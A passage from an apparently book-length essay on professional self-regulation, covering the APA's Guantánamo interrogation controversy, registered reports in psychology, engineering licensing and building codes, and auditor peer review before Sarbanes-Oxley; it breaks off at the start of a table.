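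Critics inside the APA fought this policy for years, and in 2010 the association barred members from using Standard 1.02 to defend human rights violations. In 2014 the journalist James Risen accused APA officials of having worked with the government on the policy. The board hired David Hoffman, a lawyer at Sidley Austin and former federal prosecutor, who produced a 542-page *Independent Review Report* (2015).

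Hoffman concluded that APA officials, chiefly the ethics director, had coordinated with Defense Department officials to keep the 2005 guidelines loose enough that they restricted the department no more than its own rules did. In his account, their main motive was to please a department that employed many psychologists and had helped the profession grow. He did not find that the APA had written the 2002 wording with interrogations in mind. That is more worrying, in a way, because an ordinary clause about legal conflicts proved useful for something its drafters had not considered.

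In August 2015 the APA's council voted 157 to 1 to ban psychologists from national security interrogations, though not from police interviews. Within months the military had sharply cut back its use of psychologists with Guantánamo detainees. So a clear professional ban could influence even the Pentagon, but this one came about ten years late. The council has since adopted guidelines on operational psychology, meaning psychological work for the military, intelligence agencies and police. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology reports that the guidelines will run until the end of 2028.

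### Complaints against individuals

Psychologists and human rights groups also filed complaints against particular people. One complaint concerned John Leso, an Army psychologist who had advised interrogators at Guantánamo. The APA closed the case at the end of 2013 without bringing charges. New York's licensing authorities had already declined to investigate, partly because, they said, advising interrogators wasn't the practice of psychology. A court held that the psychologist who had complained to them had no standing to challenge that decision.

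Mitchell had left the APA in 2006, which put him out of reach of its ethics committee, and the Texas licensing board dismissed a complaint against him in 2011. But two former prisoners and the family of a third, who had died in custody, sued Mitchell and Jessen, who settled on confidential terms in 2017.

Hoffman found that the APA's ethics office had prioritized protecting psychologists over protecting the public when it handled such complaints. The Shipman Inquiry had reached a similar conclusion about the regulator of British doctors a decade earlier. The state boards' failure is harder to attribute to loyalty to colleagues. The boards existed to protect patients from bad therapists, and prisoners under interrogation weren't patients.

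### The critics of the Hoffman report

Some of the people Hoffman criticised say his account is false. Three retired military psychologists, Morgan Banks, Debra Dunivin and Larry James, sued Hoffman, Sidley Austin and the APA for defamation in 2017, alleging that he wrongly accused them of promoting torture, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Banks v. Hoffman*. They argue that the military already had rules against abuse by 2005. If so, guidelines that went no further than those rules weren't a cover for cruelty. Two former APA officials, including the ethics director, also sued, but their employment contracts required them to go to arbitration, according to the D.C. Court of Appeals' *Banks et al. v. Hoffman et al* (2023).

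A trial court dismissed the suit in 2020 under a Washington, D.C., law meant to stop people from using lawsuits to silence critics. For years, the appeal centered on whether the law was valid. In November 2025 the full appeals court unanimously upheld the law, according to Zuckerman Spaeder's *D.C. High Court Upholds the District's Anti-SLAPP Act*, a law firm's commentary. But on 15 May 2026 a panel of the same court revived the suit and ordered discovery, in which the parties must hand over evidence.

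The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026) filed a brief urging the full court to rehear the case. It objects that the panel looked only at whether a juror could read one document, the military's March 2005 guidance for psychologists, as contradicting Hoffman. TechFreedom (2026), a think tank, also wants a rehearing, because the panel left open whether merely linking to the report could count as republishing it.

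After nine years, the courts have not decided whether Hoffman was right, and they may never do so. If the psychologists count as public officials, they must prove that Hoffman knew the statements were false or seriously doubted them, so Hoffman would win if he had made an honest mistake. The dispute is mostly about motives and how strict the military's rules were. Whoever is right about those, people with ties to the military held most of the votes on a task force about military work.

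### What the ethics committee does now

In 2018 the American Psychological Association (APA) announced that it would accept a complaint against a member only if no other forum could hear it. *Complaints Regarding APA Members* explains that this is because the association can't take away a licence, award money or investigate as a government body can. If a licensing board makes a serious finding against a member, the APA then reviews the case. Only current members can see its list of members who were expelled or who resigned while under investigation, so a patient choosing a therapist can't check it.

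Pope (2018), in *The American Psychological Association Outsources Adjudication of Ethics Complaints*, objected that whoever hears a complaint will apply their own rules rather than the APA's. For example, the APA forbids sex with a former client for at least two years after therapy ends, but many states may have no such rule. A company's human resources department might judge its own psychologist. A complaint about Guantánamo could now go to the military chain of command, leaving the government to judge whether its own orders were ethical.

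The APA is probably right that a state board can do more about an ordinary complaint against a licensed therapist. Pope's objection is much stronger when the employer is the problem, since that is when a psychologist most needs an outside body to appeal to. But the APA's handling of the Guantánamo complaints doesn't suggest that continuing to hear complaints would have helped much.

The American Psychological Association's ethics committee still adjudicates possible misconduct and advises on applicants who disclose past misconduct, but its role in advice and education is growing, according to the *EC Call for Nominations 2027-2029*. Members should expect to spend five to ten hours a month on committee work. *Ethics Committees Reimagined* describes a similar shift at the American Psychiatric Association, which has gradually moved from judging complaints to teaching.

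The APA is fully revising the code for the first time since 2002. A 90-day comment period on a draft closed on 19 March 2025. It drew more than 2,650 comments, and 66 groups sent in views, according to the Society of Addiction Psychology (2025). The task force expected to finish reviewing the comments by early 2026, but *Ethics Committee Presents*, the programme for the APA's convention that August, still listed a session on the "current draft".

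Members have a say in this revision, as they did in 1953, but of a different kind. The National Academy of Neuropsychology's *APA Ethics Code Revision March 2025* (2025) gave its members wording on keeping psychological tests secret and on observers at assessments, which they could paste into their comments. The neuropsychologists may well be right about test security, but a committee that receives a thousand copies of one paragraph mostly learns who is organised. It would learn more about what members run into at work from a thousand descriptions of awkward situations.

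### Changing the methods instead of the people

Psychology's other major failure was research fraud. In 2011 the Dutch social psychologist Diederik Stapel admitted inventing data, and journals eventually retracted 58 of his papers. Ethics codes already forbade fabrication, and reviewers had approved the papers. Junior researchers at his university exposed the fraud.

Honest researchers were also producing unreliable results. Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn showed in 2011 how this happens. A researcher might measure two outcomes and report the better one, add more participants if the result is not quite significant, or drop an inconvenient condition. Each choice can seem reasonable. In their simulations, combining four such choices raised the chance of finding a nonexistent effect from 5 percent to 61 percent.

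In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, reported the results of repeating 100 published studies. Ninety-seven percent of the originals had found a statistically significant result, but only 36 percent of the replications did, and their effects were on average about half as large. The gap was too large for psychologists to ignore, but it doesn't mean that all the findings that failed to replicate were false. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues pointed out that some replications had changed the original procedure, and a sound study can fail to replicate by chance.

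One response was the registered report, which the journal *Cortex* introduced in 2013. Researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis before collecting data. Reviewers can ask for changes, and if the journal accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the paper whatever the result. After the study, reviewers check that the researchers followed the plan. Researchers therefore have much less reason to adjust their analysis to get a more interesting result.

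*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 randomly chosen ordinary papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96 percent of the ordinary papers but only 44 percent of the registered reports.

Some arithmetic helps to explain why 96 percent is suspicious. Suppose half of all the hypotheses that psychologists test are true, a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect, and it has a 5 percent chance of "finding" a false one. Then the share of positive results should be:

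0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 42.5%

Even if every hypothesis were true, only 80 percent of studies would succeed. Scheel notes in *Positive result rates in psychology* that real studies have notoriously low power, meaning a low chance of detecting a true effect, so a success rate near 100 percent probably reflects unreported results. If 44 of every 100 studies honestly succeed, journals can reach 96 percent by publishing all 44 and only 2 of the 56 failures. Fewer failures have to go unpublished to reach that rate if researchers turn some of them into successes by adjusting the analysis.

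The comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from either practice. Researchers chose their own format, and those who chose registered reports may have been testing riskier ideas. Many were repeating earlier studies that they may have doubted. Replication can't be the whole explanation, because only about half of the registered reports that tested new ideas confirmed their first hypothesis. Scheel and colleagues say only that less publication bias, fewer false positives, or both are a "plausible factor".

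The 44 percent figure also doesn't show that registered reports get the right answer. If 90 percent of the hypotheses were true but the studies had only a 48 percent chance of detecting a true effect, about 44 percent of the results would also be positive, and most of the negative results would be wrong. A better test would be to repeat the studies in registered reports and ordinary papers on similar questions and compare how often each kind gets the same results again.

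Registering the plan without a promise of publication may do less. In 2019 Thomas Schäfer and Marcus Schwarz found positive results in 64 percent of papers with a plan registered in advance, including some registered reports, and in 79 percent of other papers. Their sample and method differed from Scheel's, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but we would expect a smaller gap if journals could still turn down disappointing results.

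Registered reports work without anyone judging whether a researcher is honest, which ethics committees have always found hard to do. Registered reports would not have stopped Stapel, who could have won approval for a sensible plan and then made up the data, though he would have had less to gain from a striking result. They are also voluntary, so a researcher who wants the freedom to adjust the analysis can still send the paper to an ordinary journal.

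## Why are bridge engineers licensed and most software engineers not?

Engineers set rules for the work as well as for the people who do it. American states license the engineers who design bridges, and technical codes limit what anyone may build. Engineers usually explain both as responses to disasters, which is true of some of the codes but much less true of the licences.

### What the disasters led to

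The first American engineering licence came from bad maps. In 1903 Clarence Johnston became state engineer of Wyoming, where anyone who wanted to irrigate land with state water had to file a map. NCEES's *The History of the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying* (2020), an official history by the council that links the state boards, quotes Johnston's recollection that lawyers and notaries were drawing these maps and signing them as engineers. Johnston helped write a licensing law, which passed in 1907, and reported "a most astonishing change" in the maps within months. (Luna (2020), in *Catalysts for Regulation and Licensure in Engineering in the United States*, blames mining permits instead, but the council's account draws on Johnston's own letter.)

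Wyoming issued its first engineering licence on 8 August 1907. Three weeks later the unfinished Quebec Bridge fell into the St. Lawrence River and killed 75 workers.

Theodore Cooper, a renowned American engineer, supervised the project from New York. According to Hagley Museum and Library's *The "Best and the Cheapest"* (2025), the southern half of the bridge was nearly complete when Cooper learned that the estimate of the bridge's weight was off by eight million pounds. He decided that the error was tolerable. In the summer of 1907, engineers on the site saw steel members bending, and on 29 August one of them reached New York to tell Cooper. Cooper telegraphed the bridge company to add no more load, but the order didn't reach Quebec in time.

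A Royal Commission blamed errors of judgement by Cooper and by Peter Szlapka, the company's chief designer. A licensing board would probably have passed both men, but no one on the project could overrule them. BCcampus' *Infrastructure Disaster* recounts that the government's chief railway engineer had asked for another bridge engineer to help check the work, but the Cabinet effectively refused in 1903 and left Cooper in charge.

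Canadian engineers wear an iron ring on the little finger as a reminder of their duty to the public. Veterans at a Toronto hospital made the early rings. Camp 13's *History of the Ceremony*, from one of the groups that run the ring ritual, calls stories that the first rings came from the wreckage of the collapsed bridge "totally unfounded". Herbert Haultain, a mining engineer, proposed an oath in 1922 after a speech calling for a tribal spirit among engineers. Rudyard Kipling wrote the ceremony, which engineers first held in 1925. Wells and Kresta, in *The engineer's iron ring is part of Canada's national identity*, say that the collapse had deeply affected Haultain. It may well have, but the Camp 13 history doesn't give it as a motive. The oath has no legal force. Most provinces passed laws regulating engineers between 1920 and 1922, when Canada had more engineers than jobs and inflation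 had cut their pay, so worries about income and status probably did at least as much as the collapse to bring about those laws.

Two American disasters led directly to licensing laws. One was the failure of the St. Francis Dam near Los Angeles in March 1928, which killed about 400 people. William Mulholland, the self-taught head of the city's water department, had designed the dam. On the day it failed, he had inspected a leak there and judged it safe. In 1929 California began to register civil engineers and put dams under state supervision, including city-built dams, which were previously exempt. Mulholland had built the aqueduct that supplied Los Angeles, so a registration board would almost certainly have accepted him. A state inspector with the power to reject the design would have had a better chance of preventing the disaster. The coroner's jury agreed, and said that no great dam should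 depend on one person's judgement, however eminent.

In 1937 a gas explosion destroyed a school in New London, Texas, and killed about 300 people, most of them children. The school board had rejected the architect's plan for a steam boiler, chosen gas heaters instead, and later saved money by tapping a company's waste-gas line. Gas leaked under the building, and nobody noticed because natural gas has no smell. Texas responded by requiring engineers to register and by making suppliers add a strong-smelling chemical to gas, which warns people of a leak even when the pipes are badly fitted. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) blames faulty engineering and points out that the job didn't require a licensed engineer. That may be right, but NSPE lobbies for licensing, and this school board had already overruled its architect.

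By then, as Luna notes, 40 states already licensed at least some engineers. Disasters sped up a movement that was well under way.

### What an engineer's seal does

To become a professional engineer (PE) in the United States, a person usually needs an accredited four-year degree, four years of experience, references from other PEs, and passes in two exams, one on fundamentals and one on practice. *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (Knight and Leveson, 2002) points out that the licence usually doesn't name a specialty. A PE who has spent ten years on drains must decide whether they are competent to design a bridge, and the licensing board can punish them if they misjudge.

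The licence matters most when someone wants to build. Only a licensed professional engineer (PE) may seal engineering plans and submit them to a public authority for approval, according to the electrical trade magazine EC&M. The seal is a stamp with the engineer's name and licence number, which the engineer signs and dates. The signature means that the engineer did the work or was in "responsible charge" of it, which is roughly to have directed it closely and had the power to change it. Hundreds of people may work on a bridge, but only the person who authorises the plans needs a licence.

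An engineer's seal makes one named person answerable for the design, though it doesn't guarantee that the bridge will stand. If the design falls below the standard of a competent engineer, the board can take away that person's licence, and people injured by the bridge can sue.

An engineer can stop a project by refusing to sign, because a city won't issue a building permit without sealed plans and the contractor can't lawfully start without a permit. But the client can dismiss that engineer and look for another. The replacement has to take charge of the design and can't just stamp it, which makes switching slower and riskier. The engineer also has less power once the city has approved the plans, and may not see what the builders put up unless the owner pays for inspections.

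### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, and killed 114 people. The second-floor walkway had hung directly below the fourth-floor one. In the original design, long steel rods ran from the ceiling through the fourth-floor beams and down to the second-floor beams, with a nut under each beam to hold it up.

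Those rods were awkward to make, because they needed screw threads along much of their length. The steel fabricator proposed replacing each one with two shorter rods. One would hold the fourth-floor walkway to the ceiling, and the other would hang the second-floor walkway from the fourth-floor beam. If each walkway puts a load *P* on each connection, the nut under the fourth-floor beam has to carry:

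Original design: *P*

As built: *P* + *P* = 2*P*

It is like two people hanging from a rope, each holding up their own weight. If the lower one lets go and grabs the other's ankles, the upper person's hands have to support both of them.

Federal investigators found that the original connection would have held only about 60 percent of the load that the city's building code required. Doubling the load cut that to about 30 percent. So the original design also violated the code, although it would probably have survived that evening.

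The fabricator's drawings showed the change, and the structural engineering firm approved them without calculating the strength of the new connection. Jack Gillum's seal was on the structural drawings, and Daniel Duncan ran the project under him. In 1979, after part of the lobby roof fell during construction, the engineers agreed to check the steel there, but they missed the walkway connections again. The firm had also asked to keep a representative on site, but the owner refused to pay for one.

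Prosecutors found no evidence of a crime, but Missouri's licensing board pursued the two engineers, who argued that fabricators customarily designed connections like this one. An administrative judge rejected that defence and found both guilty of gross negligence in 1985. The board revoked their licences the next year, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 1988. An engineer who seals a design can't pass the responsibility for it to the fabricator.

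The seal was very useful after the collapse, because without it the firms involved could have kept blaming each other. It did much less to prevent the collapse. Both engineers were licensed and the city had a building code, but nobody did a fairly short calculation that could have revealed the danger.

### Engineers who don't need a licence

Most American engineers never put a professional seal on their work. Knight and Leveson report that nearly every state exempts engineers who work for a company from licensing, and that federal employees are usually exempt too. In 2001 about 40 percent of civil engineers had a licence, but only 10 percent of electrical engineers did. *Licensing professional software engineers* (2014) says these "industrial exemptions" cover power and telephone utilities and businesses that manufacture a product. So an engineer normally needs a licence to design a footbridge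 but not a car's brakes.

A decent argument for the exemption is that a manufacturer can judge an engineer much better than a homeowner can, and it pays if its products hurt people. The lemons problem is therefore weaker between an engineer and an employer than between a doctor and a patient. But the people who might get hurt don't choose the engineer, and the employer may take risks with their safety that they wouldn't accept themselves.

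Massachusetts reconsidered after an accident in the Merrimack Valley. On 13 September 2018 a crew for the utility Columbia Gas was replacing an old cast-iron main. The sensing lines that measured pressure for the neighbourhood's control valves were still attached to the old main. When the crew cut off that main, its pressure dropped, so the valves opened wide and sent gas into homes at far too high a pressure. Fires and explosions killed one person and injured more than 20.

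A company engineer had written the work plan without addressing the sensing lines, and no PE had to approve it. The National Transportation Safety Board urged the state to end the exemption for gas work. On December 31, 2018, the governor signed a law requiring a PE to approve gas projects that could pose a material risk to the public. The law did not affect other exempt industries in the state.

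A professional engineer's review might have prevented the accident, but only if the reviewer had known about the sensing lines. The company's specialists in pressure control knew about them but hadn't reviewed the plan. The NTSB also faulted the pipe network, in which one mistake could defeat all the protection against high pressure. Extra equipment to limit the pressure would have worked even if a reviewer had been careless.

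### Testing the boiler instead of the builder

Boilers show how much rules for a product can achieve. In the early twentieth century, American boilers exploded hundreds of times a year. An explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people in 1905, and the state soon set rules for building boilers. Other states began to write different rules, which was a nuisance for manufacturers who sold across state lines. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) set up a committee in 1911 and published a model code in 1915, which states and cities then adopted as law.

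The code limited the pressure in a boiler's cylindrical shell with a formula:

maximum pressure = (*S* × *t* × *E*) ÷ (*R* × *F*)

*S* is the strength of the steel, *t* its thickness, *E* the strength of the seam as a share of the solid plate's, *R* the radius of the shell, and *F* a safety factor of at least 5. Take half-inch steel with a strength of 55,000 pounds per square inch, a seam 80 percent as strong as the plate, and a radius of 30 inches:

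(55,000 × 0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (30 × 5) ≈ 147 pounds per square inch

In theory the shell would burst at five times that pressure, which leaves room for flaws in the steel and mistakes in the workshop. An inspector from outside the manufacturer checks the boiler during construction and watches a water pressure test before the maker can stamp it as meeting the code. That inspector often works for an insurer, which has good reason to look carefully because it would pay for an explosion. A firm can sell any boiler that meets the code and none that doesn't, however skilled the firm is, so nobody has to judge whether the builder is careful.

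Explosions became much rarer over the following decades, even as boilers ran at higher pressures. Better steel and welding also helped, and electric motors replaced many small steam engines, so the decline wasn't all due to the code. Still, the evidence for licensing engineers is weaker than the evidence for the code. Johnston, who reported better maps, helped write the law, and the report is about record-keeping rather than safety. States also introduced licences alongside building codes and inspections, so it is hard to tell what licences added.

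The Hyatt case shows that codes don't replace competent people, because someone still has to notice that a connection needs checking and do the calculations. Codes also work best on familiar designs. Cooper was building the longest span of its kind in the world, and much of the knowledge needed to write rules for it came from the bridge's collapse.

Codes can also serve insiders. In 1971 employees of a firm that dominated the market for a boiler safety device helped obtain an ASME letter implying that a rival's device was unsafe. One of them was vice-chairman of the responsible ASME subcommittee. The firm's salespeople then used the letter against the rival. In *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982) the US Supreme Court held ASME liable under competition law. Engineers also limited competition more openly, by banning competitive bidding in their profession.

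### Texas licenses software engineers

Texas restricted the title "engineer" to people with a licence, but thousands of programmers were calling themselves software engineers. In June 1998 the state's engineering board recognised software engineering as a branch of engineering, and Texas became the first state to license it. The board asked two professional societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, to help with an exam.

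The board told an ACM panel that it wanted to license software engineers to protect public safety. The panel concluded that no existing test could protect the public in this way. In May 1999 ACM's council opposed licensing as premature. A year later ACM left a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society because it thought the committee's work had moved towards licensing.

*Not Now, Not Like This*, a defence of the council's decision, stated the main objection: "We do not have building codes for programs." A structural engineer can check a beam against known loads and the strength of steel, but a software engineer who sealed a program in 1999 would have vouched for it without an agreed standard, and the seal might have given the public false confidence. The article also objected that, because of the industrial exemption, the Texas scheme would cover consultants but not employees of companies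 that made dangerous systems. It suggested that bodies funded by licence fees saw programmers as a growth market.

Knight and Leveson, who chaired a later ACM task force, had more practical objections to the licensing exams. The fundamentals exam tested fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, which most programmers never study. After candidates had challenged subjective marking in court, the examiners used only multiple-choice questions, which are a poor test of judgement about safety-critical design. The examiners typically took three years to update an exam, by which time much of the technology would have changed. The pass mark was also meant to show only minimal competence, which is probably not enough for someone writing pacemaker software.

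They also asked which of the coders, testers, designers and managers on a project would need a licence. That objection is weaker, because many people work on a bridge too and only one has to sign. Deciding what the signature would cover is harder, since programmers keep changing a program after its release and a small change can have large effects.

Knight and Leveson also feared that licensing would expose software engineers to malpractice claims, which American courts had refused to hear, partly because software engineering wasn't a licensed profession. They worried that juries and insurers would then end up deciding what good engineering was. That could happen, but the ACM's members would also have had to pay for insurance. Someone hurt by bad software might well see the lawsuits as an advantage of licensing.

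After four years, the Texas licence had had "practically no effect, either positive or negative", according to *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* (Kennedy and Vardi, 2002). Kennedy and Vardi had opposed the licence from the start and expected it to do harm, so the finding contradicted their own prediction. None of their students had asked about it. The only effect they reported at Rice was that they had renamed their software engineering course "software construction".

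Until 2006 experienced programmers in Texas could get the licence without an exam. After that, according to NSPE (2018), they had to pass an exam in another branch of engineering until 2013, when a software exam developed by NSPE, the Texas board and two IEEE bodies became available. NCEES counted 81 candidates in the first five annual sittings and stopped offering the exam after April 2019. In one set of NCEES results, the software exam had 16 first-time candidates, compared with 1,608 for electrical power. IEEE-USA InSight partly attributes the low turnout to the fundamentals exam, which candidates had to pass first, and suggests that software engineers who can pass the fundamentals exam take the computer engineering exam instead.

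### Would a compulsory licence have worked?

Only 81 candidates sought this licence in total, so hardly anyone wanted it, but that doesn't show whether a licence could make software safer. Almost nobody needed one to get a job or sell a product. Parnas (2021), a computer scientist who has long campaigned for licensing, argues in *Software Engineering* that this was the central mistake. He wants laws allowing only licensed developers to create certain kinds of software, and calls progress on licensing without such laws "almost inconsequential".

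Parnas argues that a licence should test lasting abilities, such as applying basic design principles, rather than knowledge of tools that may disappear in a few years. This partly answers the complaint that exams go out of date, but someone would still have to devise a fair test of those abilities. Parnas also thinks some employers oppose licensing because a licensed engineer is supposed to put public safety ahead of the employer's profit.

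One of Parnas's examples is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Its flight-control software could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. In 2015 a Boeing engineer had asked in an email whether the system was vulnerable to such a failure, but the design didn't change. An engineer whose signature Boeing needed might have had more influence, though Boeing might also have found another engineer willing to sign.

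Warden, in *Why the software industry needs a lot of regulation*, agrees that executives can overrule engineers who object, but thinks licensing won't work for software. The United States has roughly two million software engineers, about ten times as many as it has civil engineers, and many taught themselves. Warden would instead give each project one named owner who can veto decisions that affect safety, a power somewhat like an engineer's seal but without the licence. The company could still fire that person, but a written objection based on a recognised code of ethics would help people who later sued.

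A software engineering license would still lack the building permit that gives a bridge engineer's seal its force. A bridge has a fixed site and a design that hardly changes once construction starts, so the start of construction is an obvious point to require an engineer's signature. A company can release most software from anywhere without a permit and change it the next day.

NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur (2023), in *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI*, report that every Canadian province and territory reserved the title "software engineer", though each regulated the work differently. In late 2023, Alberta dropped the restriction for software workers after technology companies complained that it hurt recruitment. Hadley (2022), in *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States*, thinks the American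 experience is a bad sign for licensing AI developers, though Sharma and others propose it.

Where faulty software can easily kill people, regulators have mostly checked the product, as under the boiler code. American aviation authorities accept a standard for aircraft software that requires developers to provide more evidence when the consequences of failure are worse. If a failure could destroy the aircraft, the developer has to show, among other things, that tests have exercised every decision in the program and that each condition can change the decision's outcome by itself. The programmers don't need a licence. But the developer proposes how serious each failure would be, and Boeing rated a failure of the 737 MAX software as less than catastrophic, which allowed the company to rely on one sensor.

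## Why did auditors lose the right to inspect each other?

An auditor checks a company's accounts for investors and lenders, but the company pays for the audit, so the auditor has less reason to be strict than an insurer's boiler inspector does. American accountants spent most of the twentieth century persuading lawmakers that they could handle this conflict themselves. For the last 25 years of that period, their main safeguard was having accounting firms inspect one another.

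### Who pays for an opinion

A company's managers prepare its accounts. In a financial audit, an outside accounting firm tests a sample of the records, asks banks and customers to confirm balances, and gives an opinion on whether the accounts fairly present the company's finances under the accounting rules. An unqualified, or "clean", opinion means they do. A qualified opinion means they do except for a stated problem, and an adverse opinion means they don't. If auditors can't get enough evidence to decide, they disclaim an opinion. *Building the architecture before the crash*, an opinion piece in Accounting Today, proposes the same four verdicts for AI systems.

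An honest company benefits from a strict auditor, because investors pay more for shares when they trust the accounts, but a company with something to hide wants a lenient one. Managers traditionally had a large say in choosing the auditor. The energy trader Enron was paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $1 million a week for auditing and consulting, according to Accountancy Age's *Andersen braced for Enron probe* (2001).

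The Houston partner who ran Andersen's audit of Enron had much more to lose from upsetting Enron than the firm did. Enron supplied roughly 0.6 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion a year, so the firm would have been foolish to risk the rest. This fits the usual argument that an audit firm's reputation is worth far more than any one client, but the partner's incentives were different. *Independent Oversight of the Auditing Profession*, a speech by a board member of the PCAOB, the regulator that later replaced peer review, describes pay schemes that required auditors to win consulting work from the companies they audited. Auditors who endangered that work by being too tough were worse off under these schemes.

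### "Our conscience"

After the 1929 crash, the US Senate considered having government auditors check public companies. The accountants' representative, Colonel Arthur Carter, proposed that companies hire independent auditors instead. Carter answered "our conscience" when Senator Alben Barkley asked him who would audit the auditors.

Congress accepted the accountants' plan. The Securities Acts of 1933 and 1934 made audited accounts compulsory for public companies and gave the new Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) power over accounting rules. The SEC left most of the rule-writing to the profession, which gave accountants wide freedom to define a service that companies were legally required to buy.

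In 1938 it emerged that senior managers at McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, had overstated its inventory and the money customers owed it by about $20 million. The auditors, Price Waterhouse, had not checked the inventory in the warehouses or asked the supposed customers whether they owed anything. Price Waterhouse said that both checks were optional at the time and that management had told it not to carry out some of them. The company's president, who was running the fraud, had set the scope of the audit.

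While the SEC was still investigating, the profession made both checks compulsory wherever the sums were large enough to matter. They remain a basic part of an audit. Like the boiler code, this rule governed the work and closed a specific gap, but managers could still pressure auditors in other ways.

The railroad Penn Central collapsed in 1970 in the largest American bankruptcy since the 1930s, and its auditor had given no adequate warning. Then investigators found that many companies had been bribing foreign officials without their auditors noticing. Senator Lee Metcalf and Representative John Moss led congressional inquiries into whether the government should regulate accountants more closely. The profession's association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), set up its own inspection system in 1977 to head off legislation.

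### Firms inspecting firms

Under this system, each member firm had a peer review every three years. By 2002 about 1,300 firms belonged, and they audited more than 99 percent of US-based public companies, according to *The Accounting Profession* (2002), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. A firm could ask the AICPA or an association of accounting firms to assemble a review team, but most picked another firm to review them. Two firms could not review each other.

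The reviewers interviewed staff and read the files on a sample of audits. They gave an opinion on the firm's quality controls, which could be clean, unmodified with some weaknesses, modified, or adverse. Reviewers could not examine any audit that was the subject of a lawsuit, although those were among the audits most likely to have gone wrong. A separate committee considered whether a lawsuit pointed to a defect in the firm's controls, but it did not decide whether the firm was at fault.

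A Public Oversight Board of five people from outside audit practice monitored the peer review system. Membership dues funded the board, and it could not compel anyone to hand over documents. In 2000 an expert panel proposed that reviewers treat the board as their client, but the AICPA refused. Peer review therefore had much the same conflict of interest as the audits it checked.

John Burton, the SEC's chief accountant in the 1970s, warned that people would see peer review as "mutual back scratching". In 25 years, no major firm received a qualified or adverse report. The finance magazine CFO described a review in which PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) found many violations of auditing standards at KPMG. A letter about the review reportedly called the findings the worst from a large firm in 15 years, but KPMG did not receive an adverse report.

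SEC staff wrote a report on serious mistakes that peer reviewers of the largest firms had ignored. The agency abandoned it after Harvey Pitt became chairman in August 2001, according to CNN/Money's *SEC cut accounting report* (2002), which relayed a Wall Street Journal story. Pitt had once been a lawyer for all five of the largest firms, but there was no specific evidence that he had cancelled the report.

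The firms also controlled the overseers' money. In December 1999 the SEC asked the Public Oversight Board to check whether firms were obeying the independence rules, which restrict, for example, owning shares in a client. Weeks later, the SEC announced that an internal investigation at PwC had found more than 8,000 violations. In May 2000, according to the board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002), the AICPA section that collected the firms' dues refused to pay for the checks. The largest firms then agreed to a smaller set of checks, but by January 2002 they had still not provided documents that the board had requested in July 2001.

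### Andersen passes

Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its earnings for years, partly by using separate partnerships to keep losses and debts out of its accounts. Deloitte & Touche was reviewing Andersen at the time. It extended the review to Andersen's Houston office, which had audited Enron, and the Public Oversight Board sent staff to observe.

Andersen passed Deloitte's review, which examined 240 audits and found "reasonable assurance" that the firm's quality controls met professional standards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen's Audit Standards Pass Review*. Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002) reported that Deloitte did criticise some of Andersen's documentation and its communication with clients' audit committees.

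The result makes some sense because the review judged the firm's controls as a whole, and a firm with thousands of clients can have decent controls and still conduct one terrible audit. But according to the PCAOB speech, reviewers habitually accepted that each error was isolated. If they do that every time, no number of bad audits will count against the firm. Deloitte would also need its own review, and only a handful of firms were large enough to conduct it.

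The members of the Public Oversight Board voted to disband it on 20 January 2002, before Andersen collapsed. Pitt had been discussing a new system with the accounting profession without including the board. The members compared their decision to that of an auditor who resigns from a client because he or she can no longer do the job.

A jury convicted Andersen in June 2002 of obstructing justice, after its staff had shredded Enron documents, and the firm stopped auditing by the end of August, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained. Also in June 2002, another Andersen client, the telephone company WorldCom, admitted that it had hidden billions of dollars of ordinary costs by booking them as investments. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act almost unanimously the next month.

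### What Congress changed

The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for audits of public companies, inspects the firms that do them, and can fine those firms or ban them from the work. It has five full-time members, of whom only two may be certified accountants. The SEC appoints the members and approves the board's budget and rules. Fees on public companies and brokerage firms pay for the PCAOB, so audit firms can't cut off its money as they did for the old board's special reviews.

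Charles Bowsher, the last chairman of the Public Oversight Board and a former Andersen partner, told Congress that public members would find it very hard to lead a board that included practising auditors, even if the auditors were a minority. Reformers of medical boards, by contrast, usually ask for a few more lay members.

The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and other firms with listed clients at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose which audits to examine, read the files and question the people who did the work. The PCAOB then publishes a report on each firm, but it keeps criticisms of the firm's overall quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

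The Act also banned auditors from keeping the books, designing accounting systems or providing certain other services for companies they audit. The partner in charge must hand over to someone else after five years. An audit committee of independent directors now hires the auditor, sets its fee and oversees its work, so the managers who prepare the accounts no longer choose who checks them. The company still pays the fee, though, and committee members may also be reluctant to challenge its managers. State boards still license individual accountants and set their education rules, including the 150 hours of college credit that most states came to require.

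### Were the old reviews worthless?

Congress assumed that peer review told investors very little. Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, tested this with 1,001 reviews from 1997 to 2003. They asked whether audit firms gained or lost public-company clients in the year after a review. Since most firms were small, they measured the change as:

(clients gained − clients lost) ÷ (1 + clients at the time of the review)

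A firm that had one client and lost it would score −1 ÷ 2, or −50 percent.

| Review opinion | Firms | Average change in clients | Firms with a net loss |
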